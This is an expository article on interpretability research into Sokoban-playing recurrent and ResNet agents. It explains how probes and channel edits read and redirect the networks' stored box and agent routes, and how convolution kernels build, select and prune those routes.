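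The Cutoff levels avoid one difficulty with the shortcut levels, the possible confusion between "never" and "wall", because their edits contain only directions. But an edit could also help simply by delaying the first push, since every extra step gives the network three more ticks to plan. Random vectors could cause such delays too, so comparing the edits with them helps test this explanation. In layer 2, the Agent-Only edits had a larger effect than delay could explain, but the Box-Only edits did not.

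### The same edits in other networks

To test whether these results depend on the DRC(3,3) design, Bush and colleagues repeated the shortcut experiments on three other networks they had trained on Sokoban. Two were DRC agents, each trained for 100 million steps. The third was the 24-block ResNet, trained for 250 million steps, the same as the main agent.

The DRC(1,9) agent has a single layer that runs nine times per step. It is weaker, solving 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels, and waiting five steps improves its performance on the medium levels by only 0.8%. Even so, the agent-route edits were very successful. As in the main agent, the box-route edits succeeded less often, but still clearly more often than random vectors. A network therefore does not need several layers to store a route that people can redirect.

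The DRC(9,1) agent is an ordinary recurrent network without internal repetition. It solves 94.2% of the unseen levels, and waiting improves its performance on the medium levels by 5.3%, although it takes more steps than the other DRC agents to form its plans. The researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four before the edits worked well. The edits then generally worked best in the layers where the probes were most accurate.

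In one exception, the probes read box direction somewhat better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing the box route was much more successful in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that layers 6 to 8 all contain the box route, but that the network changes it only in layer 6. Agent-route edits became more successful in later layers, possibly because those layers compute how the agent must walk to push the box along its route. A probe can therefore be accurate in a layer that holds a copy of the plan, where an edit has little effect on the boxes.

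The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to rebuild its plan at every step as the activations pass through its blocks. In two of four example levels, it had a complete and correct box plan by the tenth block. Here, too, the researchers multiplied the vectors by four. Both kinds of edit were very successful after the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Agent-route edits stayed effective deeper in the network than box-route edits did.

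Bush and colleagues suspect that the ResNet forms a plan in its first block and refines it in later ones, which would make the early plan easy to redirect. But the first block is also closest to the picture of the board, so a strong edit there may change the layout that later blocks receive, for example by making floor resemble wall. The network would then plan correctly for an altered level. Bush and colleagues call the evidence of planning in the ResNet preliminary in their conference slides.

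All these networks come from the same research group, and the tests use the same kinds of handmade levels. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the shortcut experiments. The closest later work, which Taufeeque and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, examines how FAR.AI's own agent stores and extends its routes.

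## Changing single planned moves in hard levels

FAR.AI's researchers object that handmade levels like the shortcut levels require little long-range planning. In the May 2025 revision of their July 2024 paper, they tested their own edits at 24,000 points in difficult Boxoban levels, trying to change a single planned move each time.

The objection applies to the edits but not to the probe scores, because Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary, unfiltered levels. The two groups also define success differently. Bush and colleagues count a shortcut edit as successful only if the agent then solves the whole level by the longer route. FAR.AI uses harder levels but a less demanding standard, counting an edit as successful if it changes the direction of a move.

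### Raising a probe's score to a set value

In the shortcut experiments, every edited square received the same vector, however high or low the probe's score was beforehand. FAR.AI's researchers instead calculate how large each edit has to be. Let *h* be the list of activations that a probe reads at one square and *p* the probe's list of weights for the desired answer, so that the score is *h*·*p*. The researchers choose a target score α and make the smallest change to *h* that raises the score to α. (In the shortcut experiments, α was a multiplier for the vector.)

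Any change to *h* has a part that points along *p* and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the change larger without affecting the score, so the smallest change has no such part and must be a multiple of *p*. If that multiple is *t*, then

$$(h + t\,p)\cdot p = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\alpha - h\cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

If the score is already at or above α, no change is necessary. The full rule is therefore

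$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

For example, a probe might have two weights, *p* = (1, 2), and a target score of α = 30. If the square's activations are *h* = (2, 1), the score is 2 + 2 = 4, which is 26 too low. The squared length of *p* is 5, so the edit adds *p* multiplied by *t* = 26/5 = 5.2. The edited activations are (7.2, 11.4), which score 7.2 + 22.8 = 30. Adding *p* once would give (3, 3), which scores 9.

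The next table applies both methods to this square and to two others with higher starting scores.

| Activations | Score before | Score after adding *p* once | Activations after FAR.AI's edit | Score after FAR.AI's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 9 | (7.2, 11.4) | 30 |
| (10, 9) | 28 | 33 | (10.4, 9.8) | 30 |
| (12, 12) | 36 | 41 | (12, 12) | 36 |

A fixed vector leaves the first square far below the target and changes the other two more than necessary. FAR.AI's rule makes a large change where the network's original plan differs greatly from the edit, and little or no change where the two nearly match.

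The desired answer also has to beat the other directions, so the researchers set the scores of the competing answers to zero. Suppose a competing direction has the weights (2, −1). Its score at the first square is 4 − 1 = 3, and subtracting 3/5 of its weights from the activations changes them to (0.8, 1.6) and the score to zero. Raising the desired answer's score to 30 then changes the activations to (6, 12). The competitor's score stays at zero because the two lists of weights are perpendicular. When they are not, changing one score also changes the other.

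The method still depends on choosing α well. When α is too low, the edit may not produce the intended move, because the rest of the network's state outweighs it. When α is too high, the agent can become unstable and act at random. A failed edit may therefore mean that the network does not use the information the probe detects, or only that α was unsuitable.

### How often the moves changed

The researchers tested probes for four properties: box direction, agent direction, the box that the agent will push next ("next-box"), and the target that will receive the next box ("next-target"). The last two provide information about order, which a map of box directions lacks.

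Each edit changes only the square where the box, target or agent is. An edit to a box's direction might write "down" on the square of a box that the agent plans to push right. An edit to the agent's direction writes a different next move on the agent's square.

The researchers report the average causal effect, which is how much more often the direction changes with the edit than without it. They also report a "best-case" effect. For each position, they try all three alternatives to the original direction and count a success if any of them works without causing an obvious deadlock (a state from which the agent can no longer solve the level).

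| Probe | F1 score | Average effect (24,000 data points) | Best-case effect (8,000 data points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The researchers say that the box probe had a strong effect, the agent probe had a mild one, and most of their probes had little effect. They describe the next-box probe as highly accurate, but do not list it or the next-target probe among those with a clear effect. A probe can therefore read the order of the boxes even if editing what it reads does not reliably change that order. The network may compute the order from other information, such as the box routes.

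The agent edits mostly seem to have had no effect, rather than disrupting the agent. If they had made it choose at random among the four moves, it would have taken any particular alternative about a quarter of the time, well above the observed 7.1%.

The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the averages. If the 24,000 tests were independent, the standard error of the 49.3% figure would be about a third of a percentage point. The true uncertainty is larger because positions from the same level resemble each other, but the sample is still far more varied than the 25 layouts used for each type of shortcut level.

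### What the best-case figure adds

The researchers introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed not to follow box edits that would lead to an obvious deadlock. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach its target.

This illustration shows how such resistance lowers the average effect. Walls surround the board, and the agent plans to push the box two squares to the right.

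| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | target |
| 3 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| 4 | agent | floor | floor | floor |

The three alternative edits at b2 have different consequences:

- "Up" sends the box to b1, against the top wall. To push it down again, the agent would have to stand inside the wall. The box can only slide along row 1, so it can never reach the target.
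- "Left" sends the box to a2, against the left wall. It can then move only up or down, and the level is lost.
- "Down" sends the box to b3. The agent can still push it right to d3 and then up to the target.

An agent that follows every edit except those that would lose the level would follow only "down". Its average effect would be 33% and its best-case effect 100%. A low average can therefore come from an agent that uses its stored plan but also checks whether a planned push would lose the level.

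The published figures don't establish that this is what happens, because three attempts raise the success rate in any case. The alternatives are moves that the agent would not otherwise make, so the average effect should be close to the success rate of a single edit. If each edit independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work in

$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 87\%$$

of positions. The reported best-case effect is slightly lower, at 82.5%. The same calculation for agent direction gives about 20%, against a reported 20.7%. The rise from the average to the best case is thus about what chance would produce even if the agent paid no attention to deadlocks. Comparing the success rates of safe and losing edits would be a more direct test.

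In more than four fifths of the positions, changing the network's state at one square redirected a box in at least one way. This best-case result shows that the network uses the information the box probe reads. But the average is a better guide to how much control the method gives, because attempts to produce a particular push succeed only about half the time.

Box edits succeeded more often in the shortcut levels, reaching a success rate of 80.6% in the third layer. Part of the difference may come from the levels themselves, because their longer route always leads to a solution and the edits never direct the agent toward a push that makes the level unsolvable.

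### Returning to a better plan

FAR.AI's researchers also found that when they stopped using edits to enforce a worse plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

They built a nearly empty level to show this, and used the box-direction probe to edit the agent's plan during its first four steps. The agent followed the edits on all four. On the fifth step, without edits, it found a shorter route and abandoned theirs.

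In another handmade level, a single edit had a lasting effect. The agent could reach a box next to a target by two equally good paths. Without any edit, it walked three steps to the right, returned to its starting square and then took the left path, wasting six moves. When the researchers used the agent-direction probe to write arrows along one of the paths, on the first step only, the agent followed that path without turning back, whichever side it was on.

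In the level where the paths are equally good, the agent has no reason to leave the one the researchers chose, so the edit determines its route. In the level with a shorter route, the network can find that route again from the positions of the walls, boxes and targets. The stored plan therefore guides the agent's moves, but the network keeps revising it as the agent plays.

The researchers suggest that contradictory plans could instead explain both the resistance and the return to better plans. They edit only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the other squares still hold the old plan. In the illustration above, b2 might hold "down" while c2 still holds "right", and b3 has no direction for the box's next move. The network may malfunction when given such contradictions, in which case a failed edit would not mean that it had evaluated the new move and rejected it.

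This explanation fits the return to the old route, since the surrounding squares can restore it, but it is less convincing for the resistance to deadlocks. "Up", "left" and "down" all contradict the "right" stored at c2, so leftover information alone doesn't explain why an edit to "down" would work more often than the others. If the agent does follow safe edits more often, the network must be using something else, such as the position of the walls or a route it can build from the new square to the target.

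Editing every square of a new route would remove much of the contradiction. In the level with two paths, the arrows along the path come close to this, but the agent there also had no better alternative. The tests of edit strength in the shortcut levels also suggest that editing more squares does not always help. In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues identify individual channels that carry the planned directions, so researchers can edit them without a probe.

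### Box edits and agent edits

In the Cambridge agent, agent-route edits succeeded more often than box-route edits in every layer, but in FAR.AI's tests, box edits had about seven times the average effect of agent edits.

FAR.AI's researchers conclude that their agent edits did so badly because the network prioritizes the box routes and uses the agent's path as secondary guidance. When several paths were available, the agent-direction probe lost influence and the box-direction probe steered the agent more effectively. If the network derives the agent's path from its box plans, a box edit also changes where the agent walks, while an edit to the agent's next step leaves the box plans that led to the original step unchanged. Deadlocks cannot explain the poor results, because walking across open floor is reversible and so most changes to the agent's path add only a few moves.

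The Cambridge results can fit this account, because the agent-route edits relied heavily on the "never" marks along the short path. FAR.AI's edits change the agent's current square and don't block any path.

### How far ahead the plans reach

The moves that FAR.AI's researchers edited are part of long plans. Their box-direction probe correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, while the median solution for an unfiltered training level takes only 30 steps.

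The 90% figure covers only pushes that took place, so it leaves out arrows for pushes that never happened, which lower the F1 score. Also, only long episodes contain a push 50 steps away. The figure supports the claim that the network plans far ahead, but it does not mean that 90% of the arrows on a board are correct.

To find out whether such long plans depend on the DRC(3,3) design, the researchers trained two other networks for the same two billion steps. One was a DRC(1,1), which has 987,525 parameters, about three quarters as many as DRC(3,3). But it has only one layer and updates it once per move, while DRC(3,3) performs nine layer updates per move.

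The box-direction probe for DRC(1,1) had an F1 score of 72.3% on the medium validation levels. It predicted near-future pushes well but distant ones less well than the DRC(3,3) probe did. The researchers conclude that DRC(1,1) also stores a plan, but mainly a short-term one. This fits its single layer update per move, which leaves it less computation for extending a route before it acts.

Thinking steps, in which a network processes the same board again without moving, made DRC(1,1)'s plans longer and more accurate, but their F1 score was still only about 60%, against 84% for DRC(3,3). Extra thinking also helped the smaller network avoid placing its first boxes too hastily. For DRC(3,3), the levels it could solve only with more thinking had longer optimal solutions. This was not the case for DRC(1,1), which suggests that its limited planning ability remained an obstacle.

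DRC(1,1) also paces at the start of levels, walking in loops without touching a box. Extra thinking steps removed about 60% of these loops, compared with 75% in DRC(3,3). The researchers infer that most of the loops give the network time to plan, but that a larger share are accidental in the smaller network. The evidence that DRC(1,1) plans comes from its behaviour and from reading its activations, not from edits showing that it acts on the plan.

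The other network was a ResNet with nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters. It solved 97.9% of the unseen unfiltered levels and 59.4% of the medium validation levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

A box-direction probe that read all of the ResNet's blocks together had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for DRC(3,3), and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Probes that read one layer at a time scored much lower, improving over the first four layers but reaching only 63.9%. As expected, the plan did not improve during the episode, because the network carries nothing over between steps.

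The researchers suggest that different layers of the ResNet work out different parts of the plan. If so, the combined probe may overstate how complete the network's plan is, because it can join pieces that the network never combines in one place. An edit to a single layer would then change only part of the plan, even though the probe reads a nearly complete one.

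## Overwriting individual plan channels

An edit based on a probe changes many activations at once, because the probe combines all the activations at a square into a single score. FAR.AI's researchers later found that they could read much of their agent's plan without a probe. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that single channels of the hidden state often stand for one planned direction, such as "a box will leave this square downward". They presented the same work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

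The researchers found the plan channels by inspecting all 96 channels by hand, 32 in each of the three layers. They guessed each channel's purpose from its activity during play, then tested the guess. They also tried several automated methods, including network pruning and sparse autoencoders, but these did not work well on this network.

### The seven groups of channels

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
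|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at every square |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent |
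| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. These 59 channels hold the plan, and the other 37 mostly hold short-term information.

Of the box-movement channels, three are for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Each next-action group has one channel per direction, all in the third layer.

FAR.AI's channel names count from zero, so L1H17 is channel 17 in the hidden state of the second layer. It is a box-down channel and marks a planned push with a strongly negative number. Other channels, such as the box-right channel L1H13, use positive numbers. Either sign works because the filters that read a channel can have positive or negative weights. Anyone overwriting a channel has to know its sign, or the edit will erase the planned move instead of adding it.

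Many labels are approximate. L1H8, for example, responds to upcoming box moves up and down as well as to the agent's moves down. L2H25 seems to track time or the expected reward in one square near the edge of the board. The channel list describes the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but the researchers write elsewhere in the paper that some matter at times and seem to play a part in harder levels.

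### Shifted channels and a check on the labels

Most channels do not line up exactly with the board. If a channel is shifted one square to the left, the entry for a box on b2 is at the position for a2, so an edit for that box has to be made at a2. The shift does not harm the network, because training adjusts the filters that read the channel. The encoder may be one source of the shifts, because its filters cover 4x4 squares and a filter of even width has no central square.

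To measure the shifts, Taufeeque and colleagues described every square by 17 features. Five describe the current board, for example whether the square holds a box or an empty target. The other twelve describe the future, with three for each direction: whether a box will leave the square that way, whether the agent will, and whether that direction is the agent's next action. For each channel, they tried all 25 shifts of these features by up to two squares along each axis and chose the one that best predicted the channel's activations in a linear regression. About a quarter of the channels needed no correction, and nearly all the others were off by one row, one column or both.

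The same regressions also check the labels. The table gives the average correlation between actual activations and those predicted from either all 17 features or only the five that describe the current board.

| Group | All features | Current board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement, including next action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
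| Unlabelled | 40.2% | 15.5% |

As expected, the entity channels can be predicted almost as well from the current board alone, but the movement channels cannot, so the movement channels carry information about what the agent will do later. However, a correlation of 66% accounts for less than half of the variation in a channel. The researchers regard the figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot capture a plan that builds up gradually or a route that the network evaluates and then drops.

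The figures for the unlabelled channels also rise clearly when the regression includes future moves, so some of the plan may lie outside the 59 path channels.

### Two pushes planned for the same square

The box-direction probes detect the next push off a square, so a route map built from them can't show a later push off the same square in another direction. Such pushes are common when two boxes have to cross the same junction. FAR.AI's network handles these cases with separate channels for the near and the more distant future. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues give "go down then right" as an example of a plan that needs both kinds of channel.

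Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The researchers tested these ranges using the AUC, the probability that a channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move happens than at one where it does not. Guessing gives 50%. The short-term box channels score above 95% for pushes in the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels approach that level for later pushes. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are listed as long-term, but only one of the ten agent-movement channels is, so the network seems to store distant plans mainly as routes for boxes.

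Suppose one box will leave a junction to the right, and another box will later leave it downward. Three channels show what happens at that square:

| Moment | Short-term right (L0H9) | Long-term down (L0H14) | Short-term down (L1H17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first push | active | active | inactive |
| After the first push | inactive | fading | active |
| After the second push | inactive | inactive | inactive |

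The change between the first two rows comes from the gate *j*, which controls how much new content enters the cell state. While the push to the right is still ahead, L0H9 contributes a large negative value to this gate in L1H17. This keeps the gate almost closed, so L1H17 stays inactive. The long-term channel contributes to the output gate of L1H17 the whole time, but the cell state holds little for that gate to pass on. Once the box has moved right, L0H9 becomes inactive at that square, the gate *j* opens, and the planned push down appears in the short-term channel.

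L0H9 stops activating because of the new image of the board. The filters that connect the image to the path channels respond to the new positions of the agent and boxes with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the move just made.

Averaged over many such squares, the short-term channel becomes active after the first push in every direction. The long-term activation fades in every direction except "up", an exception the researchers do not explain.

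Bush and colleagues had concluded that the Cambridge agent's plan was a map of directions with no information about timing. FAR.AI's channels add a rough order, because they separate pushes due soon from later ones. They do not fully determine which box the agent moves next. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first. The researchers cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch.

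### From a planned push to a move

The output layers need one move for the agent, while the plan consists mostly of routes for boxes. The channel groups link the two. Suppose the agent is on b1, the box is directly below it on b2, and the plan is to push the box down:

| Channel group | Where "down" is active |
|---|---|
| Box movement | b2, where the box is |
| Agent movement | b1, where the agent has to stand to push |
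| Grid next action | b1, because the agent is there now |
| Pooled next action | every square |

To push a box down, the agent must be one square above it, so the agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17 and shifts it up by one square. L1H17 is negative where a push is planned. The filters leading to the gates *i* and *o* have positive weights, which makes both gates negative, while the filter leading to *j* has negative weights, which makes *j* positive. The product of *i* and *j* is therefore negative, and adding it to the cell state *c* makes *c* negative. The hidden state is the product of *o* and tanh(*c*), which are both negative, so L1H18 becomes positive on the square above the box.

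These copied moves cover only the squares from which the agent pushes. The agent also has to walk to the box. The agent-movement channels fill in this path with their own extension filters, which stop at the agent and at the boxes.

The network now has a complete path and must pick out its first move. The grid-next-action channels do this during the three ticks of a step:

- At the first tick, L2H27 marks the agent's square. This is the same channel that announces the action "left" at the last tick, so its meaning depends on the tick.
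- The marked square opens the forget gates of all four grid-next-action channels, which lets a signal build up there. Some gates also subtract the box-movement channels from shifted copies of the agent-movement channels, which leaves activity only at the agent's square. Planned agent moves in one direction suppress the next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active at the agent's square.
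- A pooling operation then takes the maximum over the board and spreads it to every square of the matching pooled-next-action channel. The output layers read the move from there after the last tick.

In FAR.AI's earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers, which have 0.8 million parameters, with a 135-parameter probe that read the third layer's hidden state. The probe chose the same move as the original layers in 77.9% of cases on medium levels. Most of the computation needed to choose a move therefore happens before the output layers.

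The copying of box plans into the agent-movement channels supports FAR.AI's earlier explanation of why box edits worked so much better than agent edits. The evidence for this copying is narrower than the evidence for the end of the chain. It comes from filter weights and example positions, with L1H17 and L1H18 as the case examined in detail.

### Erasing what the channels remember

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have stored over several steps should make the agent play much worse. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by resetting groups of channels so that they lost old information but kept recent information.

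Normally, the hidden state that enters a step contains the results of all earlier steps. To reset chosen channels, the researchers run a copy of the network with an empty memory on the previous board for one step. They then put the copy's activations into those channels and leave the others unchanged. The chosen channels now contain only what the network can compute from the previous board in one step. This removes a route that took four steps to build but keeps the position of a target, which is visible in the picture.

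| Channels reset | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The drops appear to be relative to the original solve rate, because the researchers describe the network's complete failure in a similar experiment as a 100% drop. If so, the agent, which originally solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels, would still solve about 32% after a reset of all path channels, 45% after a reset of the random selection and 69% after a reset of the other channels.

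Resetting 59 path channels would probably do more damage than resetting 37 non-path channels, whatever they contained. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels removes this difference in number, and still does four times as much damage as resetting the non-path channels. It also does about 70% of the damage of resetting all 59, with 63% of the channels. The stored plan therefore seems to be spread over many path channels, and the remaining 22 cannot make up for the loss.

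The reset measures how much an agent depends on a channel's long-term memory, not how much it depends on the channel overall. The four pooled-next-action channels are in the group with the small effect even though the agent's moves pass through them. The network recomputes the next move at every step, so these channels have little old information to lose. Similarly, the entity channel L1H10 marks boxes, targets and the agent, which the network can always see. When the researchers disabled this channel in a separate test on 20 levels, the agent's behaviour changed in 18.

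A drop of 10.5% is still substantial. The researchers attribute it to stored information that helps the network choose between moves, and the regression results suggest that some of this information may concern future moves. The network can also still solve about a third of the levels without any stored plan in the path channels, apparently by planning again from the board at each step.

### Overwriting the channels during play

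The reset shows that the agent needs what the path channels store. To find out whether the channels mean what their labels state, the researchers changed them and checked whether the agent's next move changed to match. They collected 10,000 transitions, each consisting of one move from one board position to the next, and edited the activations to bring about a different move. The general form of their edits is

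$$x' = \alpha x + c$$

where *x* is the original activation, α a multiplier and *c* a constant. With α = 0, the edit replaces the old value completely.

| What the researchers edited | Transitions with a changed move |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next action | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box movement | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
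| Box-direction probe (earlier study) | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe (earlier study) | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning. Any network that plays Sokoban, even one that never looks more than a step ahead, has to represent its next move somewhere just before it acts. Overwriting the pooled-next-action channels changes the move after the network has chosen it. This confirms the last step from plan to move and shows that the researchers labelled these eight channels correctly. But the edited channels contain no information about any move after the next one, and the edit leaves the box routes unchanged.

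The score for the box-movement channels is more informative, because these channels predict pushes many steps ahead. An edit to them also has to pass through the agent-movement and next-action channels before it can change a move. Such edits change the move in 86.3% of cases, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes stored in the box-movement channels.

However, a success here means changing only one move, whereas in the shortcut experiments it meant solving the level by a whole new route. Imposing a whole route might require changing many pushes. If each attempt had an independent 86.3% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only 23% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since the network may extend a new route by itself, or lower, since it tends to return to a better plan when the editing stops.

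The agent-movement channels have a lower score, 53.2%, partly because the test sample includes moves where the agent is about to push a box. The box plan determines those moves, and the agent-movement channels have a causal effect only when the agent is walking, so editing them had little chance of working on the pushes.

### Whether the probes missed the cause

The researchers conclude from these scores that editing by channel is more effective than editing by probe. This may be because the probes partly rely on activations that predict the agent's moves without causing them.

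This can happen because training rewards a probe only for predicting well. Suppose one activation causes a push and a second copies the first. Both predict the push equally well, so a probe may give each a weight of 1. If both start at zero and the target score is 10, FAR.AI's rule for probe edits raises each activation to 5 to reach that score. But if the push happens only when the first activation reaches 8, the box won't move, even though the probe now predicts that it will. Someone who knows which activation is the cause can set it to 10.

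The shifts between channels could also weaken probe edits, because FAR.AI's direction probes read and change only the numbers at a square's own position. In a shifted channel, the entry for that square is at a neighbouring position, so the edit misses it.

The results for the agent's path fit this explanation. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% is far larger than the reported uncertainty, and leaving pushes in the sample does not explain the gap if the earlier sample also mixed walking and pushing.

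The evidence that the channels outperform the probe is much weaker for the boxes. The channels score only 3.8 percentage points higher, and the two intervals overlap (84.2% to 88.4% for the channels, 80.0% to 85.0% for the probe). If both are 95% intervals from independent samples, the interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 7.1 points, which barely excludes zero. The two studies may also have used different levels. The probe study took its data from the hard set, while the channel study uses the medium validation levels unless it states otherwise, and this could easily account for a few points.

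Edits to this representation redirect the box in 82.5% of positions, so it is also clearly connected to the cause of the moves. The researchers write that the probes got their information from the path channels. If so, the box probe is a less precise way to reach the same plan.

The 82.5% and 20.7% are best-case figures, meaning that success in any of three alternative directions counts. The channel scores seem to follow the same rule, since the researchers count a transition as a success when the agent takes any alternative move. If so, and if the three attempts are independent, an 86.3% score corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of about 48%, close to the box probe's average of 49.3%. Knowing the channels may therefore give little extra control over which way a box goes, even though it makes the plan much easier to read.

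### Other training runs

All the scores above come from one trained network. A network from another training run could play equally well with a different internal encoding, and its channel numbers will certainly differ, because nothing in training ties a direction to a particular channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that their findings apply to any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a model, because several groups have independently trained such networks and found similar performance and similar gains from extra thinking time. They write that they cannot prove it, and these similarities don't show whether the networks use the same channels. A more direct test would be to look for path channels in other trained networks and repeat the resets and edits there.

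## Editing how a route is built and chosen

The path channels hold the plan, and the convolution filters between them build it. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from the weights of FAR.AI's network how these filters start, lengthen and stop a route, and how they choose between alternatives. They then changed some of the weights and activations involved to test whether the plan would go wrong as their account predicts.

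### How the network builds a route

The board below is an illustration, not a published level. It has one box, walls all around it and another wall in the middle.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

Two routes bring the box to the target in four pushes. The right-first route has "right" at b2 and c2 and "down" at d2 and d3. The down-first route has "down" at b2 and b3 and "right" at b4 and c4. Below, a positive number marks a planned push, although some real channels use negative numbers for this.

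The encoder starts the plan. Its 9x9 window on the board lets a channel respond to a box or target about four squares away. The filters for the box-movement channels activate squares ahead of a box and squares leading up to a target. On this board, the right channel activates at b2, where the box is, and at c4, to the left of the target. The down channel activates at b2 and at d3, just above the target. Some filters do less, such as the one for the box-right channel L0H17, which starts routes only on the squares of the agent and the boxes.

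Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. A linear kernel copies an activation to an adjacent square in the same channel, with separate kernels for extending a piece forward and backward. The right channel's forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, so "right" at b2 leads to "right" at c2. Its backward kernel copies activation one square to the left, so "right" at c4 leads to "right" at b4.

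Turn kernels pass activation from one direction channel to another. Pushing a box right from c2 brings it to d2, so "right" at c2 activates "down" at d2. The same kernel also works backward. A box has to reach d2 before the agent can push it down from there, so "down" at d2 activates "right" at c2.

For the right channel, the total input at a square *s* is roughly

$$z_R(s) = k\,R(s) + a\,R(s_{\text{left}}) + b\,R(s_{\text{right}}) + t\,[D(s_{\text{above}}) + D(s_{\text{right}})] - w\,D(s) + e(s)$$

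This simplifies the researchers' description by leaving out the four gates, the three layers and the up and left channels. *R* and *D* are the activations of the right and down channels, and the subscripts denote neighbours of *s*. The weights *a* and *b* come from the forward and backward linear kernels, and *t* comes from the turn kernel. The last term, *e*, is the input from the board, and *k* and *w* control the choice between competing directions.

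In the real network, the linear weights are much larger than the turn weights, so a route tends to run straight and turn only when something stops it.

Without something to stop them, the kernels would extend the route too far at both ends. The forward kernel would carry "right" from c4 onto the target at d4, where the box should stay, and the backward kernel would carry "right" from b2 to a2, behind the box. In L1H13, a box-right channel, the encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by sending negative input to the squares just beyond the two ends of the route. Walls also receive negative input.

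The clean pattern of forward, backward and turn kernels comes from averaging over many channels, so it describes what the kernels do together. When the researchers plotted every kernel that connects one box-down channel to another, many showed the ideal pattern but most did not.

Each convolution can extend a route by only one square, but the network has several channels for the same direction in different layers, so a route can advance in each layer during one tick. In a 20x20 level, the routes had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, according to the paper's text. The supporting figure's caption instead gives the time as the fourth tick, which is the first tick of the second step. Both times are consistent with the limit of one square per layer update.

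The routes also tend to grow toward boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers say they cannot yet explain this.

### Choosing between two routes

On the small board, b2 now holds both "right" and "down", but the agent can push the box only one way. The network resolves this by winner-takes-all: at each square, every direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. Considering only these two effects, one update changes the activations at b2 to

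$$D' = kD - wR, \qquad R' = kR - wD$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D' - R' = (k + w)(D - R)$$

If *k* + *w* is greater than 1, even a small gap grows with every update. Once the gap is wide enough, the sigmoid in the gates turns it into a nearly yes-or-no choice. An exact tie would last forever under this formula, but in FAR.AI's network "down" strengthens itself more than "right" does, which breaks ties.

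Only the short-term channels compete in this way. If the long-term channels also competed, a push planned for now would erase a different push planned for the same square later.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism in a level with two equally good routes, like the one above. Without any edit, both routes appeared early with similar activations, then the slightly stronger one took over and switched off the other within the next steps. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In their slides, they describe the edited network as "not able to select the plan".

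This edit is more specific than most of the earlier ones because it removes only the suspected links, without directly editing any activations. The plan also fails in the particular way expected under the account, rather than breaking down generally. But the demonstration uses one handmade level and shows the effect on the channels, not on the agent's play. An agent with two active routes would not necessarily stand still, since directions also suppress one another in the channels that pick its next move.

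The winner-takes-all mechanism explains how the network selects the stronger of two routes, but not always why that route was stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changes which plan the network selects, in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

### Backing out of a dead end

Suppose that d3 on the small board is also a wall. The right-first route is now impossible, but the network may begin to build it anyway, because each filter covers only a small part of the board. The failure then has to travel back from the wall to the box:

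- The route grows from b2 to c2, turns, and puts "down" at d2.
- The wall puts a negative number in the down channel at d3.
- The backward linear kernel carries this negative number from d3 to "down" at d2.
- The turn kernel carries it on to "right" at c2, and the right channel's backward kernel takes it to "right" at b2.

"Right" weakens at b2 until "down" is stronger there, and the network keeps the down-first route. The researchers call this backtracking. It needs no separate mechanism, because a convolution treats positive and negative values alike. A filter that turns 0.8 at one square into 0.6 at the next also turns −0.8 into −0.6, so the kernels that build a route can also remove it.

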